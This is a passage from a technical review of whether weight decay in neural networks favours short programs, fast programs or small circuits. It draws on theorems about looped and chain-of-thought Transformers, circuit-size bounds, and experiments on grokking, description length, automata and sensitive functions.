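These results don't rule out a connection between random weights and short programs. Musat leaves open whether networks with an unlimited expected number of non-zero weights might still favour some programs in a useful way, and notes that earlier work on networks without loops found positive results. But the theorem by itself doesn't show that a typical looped network with a moderately small norm runs a short program, let alone a slow one.

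### Chain of thought with a fixed set of weights

Musat expects the theorem to hold for most looped networks that have fixed precision and can run any program, but the proof covers only one architecture. Chain of thought also reuses a network's weights, and separate work shows that a fixed set of weights is enough for it to carry out computations of any length.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, show that for any Turing machine, a Transformer with a fixed number of parameters and a fixed number of bits per parameter can simulate that machine on inputs of any length, as long as the context window is long enough. If the Turing machine is universal, a single Transformer can compute any computable function from a prompt that describes a program for it.

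The construction treats the context window as a queue. Each token records one tape symbol and the current state of the machine. To write the next token, the network reads the oldest and newest tokens and applies the machine's rule. It adds the result to the end of the queue, and the oldest token drops out. One layer with one attention head is enough. The tape circulates through the queue, so moving to a neighbouring cell may require rewriting the entire tape. A computation with t steps and s tape cells therefore takes on the order of t × s tokens.

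The window needs to hold only about s tokens, however large t is. Li and Wang prove that a network with a window of a given length can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with a proportional amount of memory. For longer inputs, the network changes only in which position it treats as the oldest in the window, so its weight norm does not depend on the number of steps.

Writing t × s tokens is very slow. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces the number by using more attention heads or more layers. Let h be the number of heads multiplied by the number of layers. For a Turing machine with two tapes, each step takes on the order of s^(12/h) tokens. If s is a million tape cells, and we ignore constant factors, each step takes a million tokens for h = 12, a thousand for h = 24 and ten for h = 72.

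Those extra heads and layers need their own weights, so the faster networks among these constructions have more non-zero weights, and a weight penalty would favour the slower ones. Some other construction might be both fast and small, since Li and Wang aim for speed and do not try to minimise the norm.

A network can also do some of this work without writing it out. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) combines chain of thought with looping, so that the network makes L passes for every token it writes. It proves that this reduces both the number of tokens and the length of the context window by a factor of L, up to a limit that depends on the memory the computation needs. The size of the network stays fixed and the total number of passes stays about the same, so a weight penalty favors neither written nor unwritten reasoning in this construction.

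### Is there a logarithmic charge for time?

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, build larger Transformers for longer computations. For a step limit T chosen in advance, the number of layers grows in proportion to log T, and the total number of parameters grows at most as (log T)³.

The growth comes from the way the network finds information in its own text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual method. The network records each step of the Turing machine as it goes. To find the symbol under the machine's head, it adds up all earlier head movements to get the current position, looks for the last time the head was there and reads what the machine wrote then. This takes about one token per step, far fewer than Li and Wang's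 queue, but the network has to distinguish up to T positions, which takes about log₂ T bits.

Many earlier constructions store the bits of a position in individual activations, the numbers that pass through the network, so longer computations require activations with more digits. The weight norm doesn't measure those digits. In the hard-max version of their construction, Brösamle and Eckstein restrict the activations to −1, 0 and 1, so a position has to be spread over about log₂ T neurons. The network then finds the right token by binary search, with a separate layer for each bit.

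The weight matrices in this version also contain only −1, 0 and 1, so the sum of squared weights, excluding biases, equals the number of non-zero weights. This sum grows at most as (log T)³. Going from a thousand steps to a million doubles log T, which multiplies the bound by eight. The same increase multiplied the norm of the untied Rule 110 network by a thousand.

Running for longer doesn't always require this growth. The network in Li and Wang's queue construction stays the same size for every T and writes more tokens instead. Softmax attention doesn't require the growth either. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax Transformers with chain of thought can also run any program. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, the size of that construction stays fixed, but the number of tokens grows exponentially with the number of steps, and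 the number of digits grows in proportion to the number of steps.

A second construction by Brösamle and Eckstein lets the model stop from time to time, write a summary of the machine's current state and continue with only that summary in its context. The number of layers then grows with the logarithm of the memory used and no longer depends on the number of steps. This suggests that the logarithm measures the extra layers needed to find the right place in a long context. With regular summaries, a long computation doesn't need a long context.

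Their experiments with Sudoku puzzles fit this explanation. They trained small Transformers to imitate a search procedure that tries a digit, follows the consequences and backtracks at a contradiction. Six layers were enough when the model wrote summaries. Without summaries, a model of the same size did badly on puzzles that required up to about 16,000 tokens, even after training on puzzles of that length. Training for longer helped only partly. A model with eight layers performed well, but raising the precision of the activations from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

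A larger model with 12 layers learned to write summaries by training on puzzles that took at most 4,096 tokens each. It then solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took between one million and nine million tokens each. It still had 12 layers, so running hundreds of times longer did not require a deeper network. These experiments measured accuracy, not weight norms, and each puzzle needed about the same amount of memory however long the search took.

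The logarithm in the construction without summaries therefore seems to come from searching a long context, and only indirectly from running time. Brösamle and Eckstein acknowledge that it is an open question whether even the search requires it. Some of it may be avoidable, because the stages of a binary search are very similar and a looped network might be able to use the same weights for all of them. Even if the logarithm is necessary for networks that write one token per step, it would differ from the penalty in a speed prior. The network would need enough layers for the longest run it can handle, so its norm would be the same on an input where it stops after ten steps.

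## Theorems for networks with separate weights in every layer

An untied network has to store every step it takes, even a repeated step that a looped network would store only once. Its norm therefore grew with the number of units in the Rule 110 example. Jacot proves a much more general link between weights and circuit size. This result is the best theoretical evidence that some norm of the weights measures computation, but weight decay doesn't shrink that norm.

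### Pruning a residual network

Jacot studies residual networks in which each layer turns a list of activations α into

α + W·ReLU(Vα).

The matrix V reads from the activations and W writes the result back. Every layer has its own V and W, and the network can be as deep and as wide as necessary.

The idea is to turn such a network into a small circuit by deleting most of its connections. For each weight θᵢ, multiply its size by the sensitivity of the output to it. The product, aᵢ, is roughly how much the output would change if the weight vanished. Adding up these products gives

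R_lin(θ) = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ.

If we delete weights at random and enlarge the remaining ones so that each weight keeps the same value on average, the errors from separate deletions partly cancel. Weights with a larger aᵢ are more likely to be kept. With the best choice of probabilities, about R_lin²/ε² connections are enough to keep the typical error at ε.

Suppose a network has a million connections, each with an influence of 0.00001, so that R_lin is 10. For an error of 0.1, it needs 10²/0.1², or 10,000, connections. We can delete 99 out of every 100 and make the rest a hundred times stronger. A network of ten million connections, each with a tenth of the influence, has the same R_lin and would also shrink to 10,000, so the original size doesn't matter.

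This argument assumes that the effects of many deletions simply add up, which is only approximately true. To make the proof rigorous, Jacot uses a stricter measure, R(θ), which multiplies the weights on each path through a hidden unit by the largest signal that can arrive there and by the most that later layers can amplify the result. R is at least half of R_lin. The pruned network then becomes a circuit of about R²/ε² gates, up to logarithmic factors.

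### From circuits to networks and back

The circuits in the theorem are made of AND, OR and NOT gates acting on binary digits, so they can only approximate a real-valued function. Jacot therefore looks at how fast the smallest circuit grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. If its size grows as ε^(−γ), making the error ten times smaller takes 10^γ times as many gates.

The theory works best when γ is greater than 2, which Jacot calls the "Harder than Monte Carlo" regime. A Monte Carlo method estimates an average from random samples, and cutting its error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many samples. It can estimate the sum of a million functions by computing only some of them. If the computation each function needs grows faster than the number of samples as the allowed error shrinks, sampling adds little to the total. Jacot estimates that γ is about 18 for language models, based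 on how slowly their test error falls with more data.

Jacot converts a circuit to a network by replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum, and NOT with a change of sign. Each replacement takes a few units and doesn't magnify its inputs, so every gate adds a limited amount to R. The network starts with a coarse approximation and adds finer and finer corrections. The finest corrections need the largest circuits, but they change the output very little, so they get a small multiplier.

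Converting a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates. With γ = 3 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates. Its finest correction has a multiplier of about 0.1, so R is about 100, and pruning the corresponding network leaves 100²/0.1², or a million, connections. Minimising R therefore guarantees a circuit whose size is at most roughly the square of the smallest circuit's size.

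That is a loose guarantee, since a million gates can do a lot of computation that the task doesn't need. Jacot suspects that the worst case applies only to functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular. The bound is tighter for functions composed of smooth pieces. If each piece has six inputs and two derivatives, the best possible γ is 3 and the guaranteed γ is 4.5 instead of 6.

R is also large for steep functions, even if they are easy to compute. For example, suppose a function is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 with a slope of 2³⁰ and then stays at 1. If the input has 30 binary digits, a circuit can compute the function by checking whether any digit is 1, which takes 29 OR gates. But R is at least as large as the slope, so it is over a billion.

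Despite these gaps, R behaves very differently from the norm of a looped network. Jacot notes that the smallest circuit is a poor substitute for the shortest program when the program runs for much longer than its length. For example, an untied network would need separate weights for each of the more than a trillion steps in the previous section's slow prime-testing program, so a network that stored the table of primes would be far smaller.

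The theorem concerns the smallest possible R, and Jacot leaves the behaviour of gradient descent to future work. No known method for finding the smallest circuit does much better than trying every circuit. Jacot hopes that the good behaviour of sums in the harder regime will make the search easier for neural networks, because they could learn one subcircuit at a time.

### What weight decay shrinks instead

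R depends on how much each weight influences the output, while weight decay depends only on each weight's size. In a deep network, the two can differ greatly.

The look-up table for ten steps of Rule 110 has at most 2,097,152 units. Each adds at most 41 to the sum of squares, so the table's total is below 86 million. The step-by-step version's total for ten steps is about 81, or 63 with the encoding of live cells that gives a smaller sum.

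We can shrink the table's weights until each unit has 1/2²⁷ of its original effect. The table then adds less than 1 to the sum of squares. To restore the output to its original size, we then add 27 layers that each compute α + ReLU(α), which doubles a positive number. Each of these layers has two weights of 1, so together they add 54. The sum of squares for the whole network is therefore less than 55, which is smaller than the sum for the ten steps the table replaces.

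R doesn't fall when the table's own weights shrink, because the later layers magnify their influence by the same factor. Storing a live cell as 0.1 instead of 1 doesn't change R either, though both affect the plain sum of squares. Each additional step of Rule 110 makes the table four times larger but requires only two more doubling layers, which add 4 to the sum. The sum of squares therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, even though the number of units grows exponentially.

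This loophole depends on weights that can be arbitrarily small. Musat's looped networks exclude it because every non-zero weight must be at least δ. The floating-point numbers used in ordinary training can represent values millions of times smaller than 1 without losing relative accuracy, so the hardware allows it. This does not show whether gradient descent would find such a solution.

Jacot's earlier work on deep networks without residual connections supports the same conclusion. Jacot found that, to a first approximation, whether such a network can represent a function with a small sum of squared weights depends on a kind of rank. The rank of a function is, roughly, the smallest number of values that can carry everything the output depends on. A function that reduces its input to a single number therefore has rank 1, even if computing that number takes a huge circuit. Rank matters because,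 as in the Rule 110 networks without residual connections, every value carried from layer to layer adds to the norm, and in a very deep network this outweighs all other contributions.

So the theorem about circuit size doesn't transfer to ordinary weight decay. The plain sum of squared weights still reflects the number of units in a network built in a fixed way, as in the Rule 110 example, but the network with the smallest sum may be built quite differently.

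### The surcharge for depth

Depth enters Jacot's bound in one place. When the proof turns a circuit into a network, it doesn't simply count gates. If the circuit has L layers with n₁ to n_L gates, the bound on R grows with

(n₁^(2/3) + n₂^(2/3) + … + n_L^(2/3))^(3/2).

For the same total number of gates, this is larger when they are spread over more layers:

| Arrangement of 1,000 gates | Value of the formula |
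|---|---|
| 1 layer of 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 layers of 100 | 3,162 |
| 100 layers of 10 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 layers of 1 | 31,623 |

The extra factor is largest when all layers have the same number of gates. It then equals L^(1/2), so for 100 layers it is at most 10. The paper gives L^(1/3) instead, but this seems to be a mistake. Its concavity argument shows that the sum inside the brackets is at most L^(1/3) times the 2/3 power of the total number of gates. Raising this bound to the power 3/2 turns L^(1/3) into L^(1/2), which matches the table.

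A penalty on R would therefore put serial computation at a modest disadvantage. Doubling the length of a chain with equal layers multiplies the formula's value by about 2.8, while the number of gates only doubles.

Even this extra amount may not be fundamental. The exponent 2/3 comes from dividing the permitted error among the layers. The proof allows for the worst case, in which the errors from all the layers push the output in the same direction, so each of 100 equal layers may contribute only a hundredth of the total. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and each layer may contribute a tenth. Repeating the calculation with independent errors gives an exponent of 1, which removes the extra amount. R_lin, which treats the deletions as independent, doesn't have it either. Jacot also thinks the exponent is probably an artefact of the proof or of its definition of R.

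### Two layers and the shortest formula

For one small family of untied networks, the plain squared norm exactly matches a measure of size. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with two layers of weights that correspond to logical formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula joins clauses with OR, and each clause joins literals, which are inputs or negated inputs, with AND. For example, "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" is true when exactly one of A and B is true. It has two clauses and four literals, counting every appearance of an input.

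The weights in the first layer can only be −1, 0 or 1. A fixed rule sets the biases so that each hidden unit outputs 1 exactly when its clause is true. For example, the unit for "A and not B" computes ReLU(A − B). Each non-zero weight in the first layer represents one literal, so the smallest squared norm of that layer is the number of literals in the shortest DNF formula. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) gives the proof, which also allows the network to negate the whole formula.

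Formula length measures circuitry rather than serial time, since all these networks have the same depth. The parity function shows how much the length can vary at that depth. Parity is 1 when an odd number of its k inputs are 1, and its shortest DNF formula has k × 2^(k−1) literals, which is 32 for four inputs, 448 for seven and over 10 million for twenty.

A deeper network can instead keep a running answer p and update it for each new input x:

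p + x − 2·ReLU(p + x − 1).

With residual connections and weights limited to −1, 0 and 1, each update adds 10 to the sum of squared weights and biases. The total is 60 for seven inputs (six updates) and 190 for twenty (19 updates). A weight penalty would therefore be smaller for 19 serial steps than for half a million parallel clauses. Under these restrictions, extra depth lowers the norm because the network can reuse intermediate results.

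The gap is smaller if the two-layer network's biases can take any value. The network can then count the ones and use a zigzag function built from ReLU units to tell odd counts from even ones, and the number of units grows only in proportion to k.

Mingard also tested whether a weight penalty leads a search to short formulas. The networks had seven inputs and 128 hidden units. Mingard trained them on 16 to 96 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested them on the rest. Gradient descent doesn't work directly on weights that can only be −1, 0 or 1, so Mingard used a random search that usually accepted changes if they reduced the error or, in some runs, the squared norm.

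Without the penalty, the search eventually learned parities of up to four inputs, but the weight norms stayed high and hardly depended on the function. With the penalty, the norms fell sharply and the networks did better on unseen inputs for parities of up to four inputs. For the parity of four inputs, the search found the shortest formula, which has eight clauses. The search still failed on longer parities with the penalty. The parity of seven inputs needs a formula with 448 literals, and more training data made the test results worse because the search kept finding simpler formulas that fitted the data but got the remaining cases wrong.

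Mingard explains the size of the effect with an approximate calculation. A penalty of strength λ multiplies a function's probability by e^(−λK), where K is the length of its shortest formula. At the experiments' strength of 0.01, an extra 100 literals make a function about a third as likely.

Random weights favour short formulas even before any penalty applies. Mingard drew 100 million random networks with four inputs and found that simple functions, especially constant ones, came up far more often than complex ones. Formula length doesn't fully explain this, since parities were much rarer than other functions with formulas of similar length. Musat looked for this kind of preference in random looped networks and did not find it.

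### Shortcuts through serial computations

An untied network doesn't have to carry out a serial computation one step at a time. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, study machines that have a fixed set of states and read a sequence of symbols. Each symbol changes the state according to a fixed rule. For example, the state could be the order of a few cards, and each symbol could name a shuffle. The shuffles here depend on the input, so the network has to combine them as it runs. In the earlier example, a network could store the combined result in advance because the same shuffle came up every time.

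A Transformer with T layers can process T symbols in sequence, one per layer. Liu and colleagues prove that about log₂ T layers are enough. They treat each symbol as a small table that lists the new state for every old state. Two tables combine into one that gives the effect of both symbols. The first layer combines neighbouring tables, the second combines the results into tables for four symbols, and so on. About seven layers are enough for 100 symbols, and about 20 for a million.

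The shortcut saves time by working in parallel, but it does more work in total. For 1,000 symbols and 60 states, the serial method looks up 1,000 transitions. The shortcut combines tables at up to 1,000 positions in each of ten layers, and each combination takes 60 look-ups, so it needs up to 600,000 look-ups. A penalty on the total number of operations would favour the serial method.

The weight norm doesn't count those operations, because a Transformer uses the same weights at every position. It depends on what each layer stores. The shortcut construction needs a width of |Q|² + |Q| for |Q| states. With 60 states, that is 3,660 units per layer, or 36,600 over the ten layers used for a sequence of 1,000 symbols. If the alphabet has two symbols, a serial layer needs roughly 120 units, one for each pair of state and symbol, so 1,000 layers need 120,000. For a sequence of only 100 symbols,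 the shortcut needs more units than the serial method, about 25,600 compared with 12,000. By this rough count, a penalty on stored units would favour the shortcut once the sequence is long enough.

The theorem shows that the fast solution exists at a reasonable width, but not that it has the smaller sum of squared weights. Each attention head in the shortcut has to pick out one of T positions whose markers are almost identical, so it needs large weights to magnify the differences. The largest weight in the construction is about 10T·√(log|Q| + log T). For 60 states and 1,000 symbols, that is roughly 33,000, and its square is over a billion. A serial network that located positions in the same way would need such large weights in many more layers, but other ways of marking positions avoid them, as in Brösamle and Eckstein's networks.

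Some automata allow even shorter computations. Parity needs only one layer, in which attention counts the ones and about 8T units then compute whether the count is odd or even. For a large class of automata, called solvable, the number of layers needed doesn't depend on T, although the width can be enormous. The smallest automaton outside this class has 60 states, which are the even rearrangements of five objects. If a widely believed conjecture about circuits is true, no fixed number of layers with reasonable width is enough for this automaton.

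The shortcuts work when the number of states is small compared with the length of the computation, so they don't help with Rule 110. A row of 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ states, and the general construction would need a width of more than 10⁶⁰.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether training finds shortcuts. They trained Transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs got over 99% of the states right on new sequences from the same distribution. Many runs were unstable, however, and the more complex automata needed more layers. Accuracy dropped on longer sequences and on sequences from a different distribution. For example, a network trained on parity with sequences that averaged equal numbers of zeros and ones made many mistakes when the proportion changed, probably because it had learned to count and the new counts had been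 rare in training.

Recurrent networks, which reuse their weights at each step, had neither problem. Transformers also avoided both problems if they wrote down each state before computing the next and their attention was biased towards recent tokens. This serial solution was slower than the shortcut but worked on lengths that were not in the training data.

Later evidence for the logarithmic number of layers is mixed. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) extends the theory to automata whose transitions carry numerical weights. Under this theory, six layers should be enough for sequences of 64 symbols. Training found a sufficiently accurate solution for more than half of the automata, but the number of layers needed didn't always match the prediction, and for some automata even the deepest networks were not accurate enough. A more thorough search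 over training settings might find accurate solutions for these automata, so the failures do not show that none exist.

Weight decay doesn't explain why the networks of Liu and colleagues learned shortcuts. Its strength was 0.0001 for all the Transformers, and a network with 16 layers can't process 100 symbols one per layer, so the choice of depth had ruled out that solution before training began. Kolaitis and Sengupta make this point more generally when they compare Transformers that have a fixed number of layers with circuits of bounded depth. However large its weights are, such a network can't perform more serial steps in one pass than its layers allow.

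Within that limit, a weight penalty acts on the circuitry the network uses. A residual network with 100 layers doesn't have to use them all. Whether the penalty favours using more of them depends on the task and on which weights are allowed. It favours the serial solution for parity when weights are limited to −1, 0 and 1, but it can favour an enormous table for ten steps of Rule 110 when weights are unrestricted. To reliably reduce serial computation in a single pass, a designer would have to remove layers instead of increasing weight decay.

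## Controlled experiments on what weight decay selects

In small experiments, researchers can train a network on a task with more than one known solution and see which one it ends up with. The main experiments of this kind concern how much a network stores. Researchers have separately studied whether exact or long computations need larger weights. If they do, the norm would penalize those computations in a second way, beyond the storage they require.

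### Two circuits that fit the same data

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. After much more training, it suddenly gets the new ones right too. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains this as a competition between two circuits in one network. A circuit here is any internal mechanism that turns inputs into answers, rather than a fixed wiring of gates. One circuit memorises the examples and the other applies a general rule. Both give the right answers on the training data, so training accuracy can't determine which one prevails.

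The network gives each possible answer a score, and the loss keeps falling as the right answer's score rises, even after the network gets every answer right. Higher scores require larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. Varma and colleagues call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same score with a smaller weight norm. Training can lower both the loss and the weight decay penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the less efficient one.

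Whether the weaker circuit disappears depends on the number of layers. In a network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. A circuit with norm P at a score of 1 therefore needs a squared norm of w^(2/κ)·P² for a score of w. Suppose that P² is 1 for the rule and 4 for the memorised table, that they use separate weights, and that their scores must add up to 1. With κ = 1, the smallest squared norm is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, reached when the rule contributes 0.8 of the score and the table 0.2. With κ = 3, the same mixture has a squared norm of 2.23, while the rule alone has a squared norm of 1. Varma and colleagues also find that the weaker circuit can either remain or disappear in their model.

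In their simulation, the rule was more efficient than the table but slower to learn, so the table grew first and the rule replaced it later. When they made the rule less efficient than the table, the rule never grew. When they made both equally fast to learn, the delay disappeared.

A table needs more weight norm for each new training example but a rule doesn't, so the theory predicts a critical training set size below which the table needs less weight norm than the rule. Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer Transformers trained to add two numbers below 113 and give the remainder after division by 113, a task with 12,769 possible inputs.

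To measure the table's efficiency, the researchers trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. To measure the rule's, they used large training sets and checked that over 95% of the size of the output came from a trigonometric method identified in earlier work. For the same score, the memorising networks' norm grew with the number of examples, while that of the networks using the rule stayed flat. Results varied a lot between random starts, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some that used the rule.

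Varma and colleagues ran grokking in reverse by taking networks that had learned the rule from all the examples and continuing to train them on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining inputs fell to nearly zero, although the rule still fitted every example in the subset. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference, as the theory predicts, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits and doesn't change which penalty is smaller.

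They also looked for networks that end up with a mixture. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six had clearly settled at partial accuracy on new inputs by the end, and one of these reached 83%.

These results are good evidence that weight decay can select for less stored structure, especially because the backwards test makes a network lose a rule it has already learned. Weight decay doesn't fully explain grokking, though, because grokking also happens without it, only more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect.

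### Weight penalties against description length

A rule that weight decay favors over a table is not necessarily the shortest rule. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares weight penalties with a penalty on description length. The networks predict the next symbol in strings from six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In one language, each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. In another, each string is a sequence of correctly matched brackets.

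Each search started with a network that solves the task exactly. A suitable penalty should keep that network or replace it with one that is at least as good. The researchers compared three penalties: the sum of absolute weights (L1), the sum of squared weights (L2), and the number of bits needed to write the network down. The bit count includes every unit and connection, with each weight written as a fraction. The weight 0.1, or 1/10, therefore takes fewer bits than the smaller weight 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000.

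Gradient descent can't minimise this bit count because it jumps when a weight changes slightly. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) plots the penalties around an exact network, and the surfaces are smooth for L1 and L2 but very irregular for description length. Abudy and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which changes networks at random and keeps those with better scores. They ran 500 populations of 500 networks for up to 25,000 generations or 48 hours.

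When the search could change both the weights and the architecture, the selected networks had these lengths in bits:

| Language | Exact starting network | Description-length penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | 139 | 139 | 460 | 600 |
| a's, b's and c's in equal numbers | 241 | 241 | 366 | 602 |
| One type of bracket | 113 | 113 | 753 | 1,140 |
| Two types of bracket | 579 | 327 | 1,629 | 2,248 |
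| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | 1,268 | 1,200 |
| Simple English sentences | 870 | 414 | 1,215 | 1,330 |

Under L2, every network became longer than the exact one, and its test loss was 1.4% to 21.3% above the best possible value. With the description-length penalty, the test loss was at most 2% above that value.

The benefit of L2 over no penalty is harder to judge because Abudy and colleagues capped the networks without a penalty at about three times the length of the exact network, to stop them growing indefinitely. All six ended up near the cap. The L2 network was less than half as long as the capped one for nested sums, but more than three times as long for one type of bracket.

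Keeping the architecture fixed in a second search made L2 look better on the easy languages. For a's followed by b's, the description length rose only from 139 to 268 bits, and the test loss was within 0.1% of the best value. For the English sentences, the test loss was still 39.3% above the best value.

Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent from the exact weights on three of the languages. For the language of a's followed by b's, the approximate description grew from 274 bits to 5,610 with L2 and 5,524 without a penalty. Most of the increase probably comes from extra digits, because almost any update turns a simple fraction into a long decimal. The test loss under L2 was only 0.3% to 4.4% above the best value.

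Weights with a small L2 norm can still hold a lot of information in their digits. Musat's theorem and Mingard's networks for logical formulas avoid this problem by allowing only a limited set of weight values. Without that restriction, a small norm is much weaker evidence of a short program.

### Short programs and fast programs

None of these tasks separates short programs from fast ones. In the modular addition networks, the rule and the table both use the same single layer, so they take the same number of serial steps. The formal language networks read each symbol once, so their running time is the length of the string. The chain of units within one step might differ in length between networks, but Abudy and colleagues don't measure it. The experiments therefore show whether weight decay favors storing more or storing less when both take about the same time.

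A better test would use a task with a short, slow solution and a longer, faster one, such as recognising primes, by trial division or by looking them up in a table. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) comes closer to this, with looped Transformers of up to 25 million parameters that learn to process sequences. A fast solution would combine neighbouring results in pairs, like the shortcuts Liu and colleagues studied. Training produced a serial solution even when the inputs included the position information that the fast one needs.

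The serial solution advances along the sequence at a steady rate. At four symbols per pass, it would need 16 passes for 64 symbols, while combining pairs would need about six. The paper attributes the use of the serial solution to weight tying. One possible reason is that each round of combining must reach twice as far back as the previous one, which may take more stored structure than repeating one local step. Because the effect comes from the architecture, it doesn't show what a weight penalty adds.

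### Sensitivity to a single symbol

The norm could still be larger for long computations if getting their steps exactly right required large weights. The best-developed theory of this kind concerns sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of input symbols that would change the output if changed alone. For the majority of three bits, changing any one bit of 000 or 111 leaves the output the same. At each of the other six inputs, two of the three possible changes alter the output, so the average sensitivity is 12/8, or 1.5.

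The average sensitivity of parity on n bits is n, because changing any bit changes whether the number of ones is odd. The average sensitivity of majority grows roughly as √n, and that of a function that returns the first bit is always 1.

High sensitivity is difficult for a Transformer because an attention head takes a weighted average over positions. If the head spreads its attention evenly over n symbols, changing one of them moves the average by only about 1/n. Later layers then have to magnify that difference, either with large weights or with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the activations at a position and divides by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is only 0.001, this division multiplies the differences by a thousand without any large weight.

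Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that a Transformer must use at least one of these methods. Let B be the amplification from all the normalisation layers together, H the number of attention heads, and C a quantity that depends on the size of the weights. Then

C × (average of B²) ≥ (average sensitivity) / √(n log n) − H/n.

For parity, the first term on the right is √(n/log n), which is about 5 for 100 symbols, 33 for 10,000 and 269 for a million. For majority and the first bit, this term doesn't grow with n, so the theorem doesn't require average amplification or weights to increase.

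Even for parity, the increase in weights could be small, because C grows exponentially with the attention weights after the first layer. If amplification stayed fixed, the weights could satisfy the inequality by growing roughly in proportion to log n. This is only a lower bound, and an actual network might need larger weights.

Hahn and Rofin trained Transformers on inputs of different lengths, up to 30 bits, while varying the weight decay and learning rate. Networks with smaller norms had more amplification. For parity, longer inputs required a larger norm or more amplification. The other functions showed no visible dependence on length over this range.

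They also followed 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity. The loss fell suddenly, just as amplification jumped slightly. Weight decay then reduced the norm, while amplification rose exponentially. The network kept computing the same sensitive function, but it relied less on large weights and more on amplification, which the weight penalty doesn't include.

That reduces robustness. Hahn and Rofin added small random changes to the weights and found that the output changed far more for parity than for the other functions, an effect that increased with input length. They also prove that for sufficiently long inputs, even tiny changes to the weights of a parity network will usually ruin it. Training therefore has to set the weights very precisely, even if their norm is small.

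Sensitivity is a poor measure of running time. A function that depends on only 20 symbols has a sensitivity of at most 20, even if it takes a trillion steps to compute. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, but computing it takes only one simple update per bit.

Writing down those updates removes the difficulty. If the network writes the parity so far after each bit, each new parity depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays constant as the input gets longer. Hahn and Rofin trained a Transformer to do this and found little fragility even with inputs of around 300 bits. Any penalty on high sensitivity therefore falls on the network that tries to answer in one pass, whereas a speed prior would penalize the one that takes more steps.

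Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, examine how common such networks are among all possible settings of the weights. They count the inputs at which no single change affects the output. For a Transformer with L layers, D activations per position and random weights, they prove that the number of these inputs is almost surely at least

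N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

once the input length N is large enough. With D = 129 and L = 4, the exponent is 11. For N = 100 that would be 10²² of the roughly 10³⁰ possible inputs, although nobody knows whether 100 is already large enough for the theorem to apply.

Parity has no inputs of this kind, so the weights that compute it at every length occupy zero volume. The weights that return the first bit, a very simple function, also occupy zero volume. Kövér and colleagues trained Transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 bits. The models learned the first bit and majority perfectly but failed on parity. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about which functions a network can learn at moderate lengths, and nothing about the norm of a solution once training finds it.

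Real normalisation layers add a small constant inside the square root to avoid division by zero, which limits amplification. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with this constant, no Transformer with fixed weights can compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin of confidence on arbitrarily long inputs. Some weights must therefore grow as inputs get longer. The required growth may be very slow, because their bound allows the effect of one symbol to increase exponentially with the squared norm. Even a network that only returns the first bit needs this growth, so it reflects the length of the input rather than the length of the computation, as does the logarithm in Brösamle and Eckstein's construction.

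### Errors that build up over loops

Looped networks have a different problem with exactness, because each pass uses the output of the previous one and errors compound. Suppose a block should copy a value but multiplies it by 0.99, perhaps because weight decay has made its weights slightly too small. The error is 1% after one pass, but after 1,000 passes only about 0.004% of the value is left.

Errors can also grow. The two-unit formula for Rule 110 is

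next state = c + ReLU(r − c) − ReLU(l + c + r − 2).

If all three cells are 1.001 instead of 1, the formula gives −0.002 instead of 0, so the error has doubled. If it doubled on every pass, it would exceed 0.5 after nine passes, and it would no longer be clear whether a cell was 0 or 1.

One solution is to make the weights more precise. That means more digits, which the norm doesn't measure. A more reliable solution is to round the state after each pass:

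R(x) = ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5).

This function turns values of 0.25 or less into 0 and values of 0.75 or more into 1. As long as one pass introduces an error of less than 0.25, the next pass starts from an exact state. Digital computers stay reliable in much the same way.

With the balanced weights from the Rule 110 example, the two rounding units add about 9.1 to the sum of squares. In a network with residual connections, erasing the old value adds another 4. A looped residual network that rounds after every step therefore has a squared norm of about 21, compared with 8.12 for the exact formula alone. This total is the same whether the network runs for ten passes or a million. An untied network must store the rounding units again each time it uses them, so exactness adds to its squared norm at every step, but the norm still measures the amount of circuitry stored.

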